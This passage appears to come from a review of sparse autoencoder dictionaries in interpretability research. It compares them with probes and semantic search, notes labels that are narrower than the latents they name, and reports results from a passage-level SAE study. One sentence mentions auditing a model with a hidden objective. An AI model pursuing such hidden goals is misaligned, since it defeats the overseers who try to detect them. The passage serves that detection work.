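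In both cases the researchers examined the latent before the probe, so they already knew what they were looking for. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that they would have made the discovery without the dictionary. Both datasets also came with labels, which a probe needs and an auditor may not have. As Kantamneni and colleagues say, latents have the practical advantage of splitting a classifier into several concepts, whereas a probe offers only one direction to interpret.

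Simpler methods can compete with dictionaries even when the data is unlabelled. In the audit of a model with a hidden objective, semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query, also proved a good baseline. Many of the case studies that search a whole suite began with a contrast the researchers had chosen, such as familiar and unfamiliar names, so they could have computed a difference-in-means vector from the same texts. By Peng and colleagues' own definition, only what the latents revealed beyond that contrast counts as discovery.

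Discovery also depends on the qualities that the benchmarks test. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone testing for Italy with labelled examples would find this latent anyway, but someone browsing the labels to see what the model represents would miss it. A rough or partly wrong label can still be a useful lead, since the researcher can then collect examples and train a probe. The distinction is therefore a sound guide to when to use a suite, but there is still evidence that many entries are narrower than their labels, or different from them.

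The suites may also be better at discovering some kinds of concept than others. They reconstruct the activation at each token, which rewards latents for spelling and formatting as much as latents for meaning. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% represented a concept that surface cues couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary token-level dictionary.

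The passage-level version also detected reasoning in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. After the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", it found 66% of these cases, while two token-level dictionaries found under 5%. These figures only compare dictionaries, so they don't show that the passage-level version would beat a linear probe. If the result carries over to Gemma and Llama, though, the suites for those models would cover words and phrases much more fully than plans, arguments or changes of approach.
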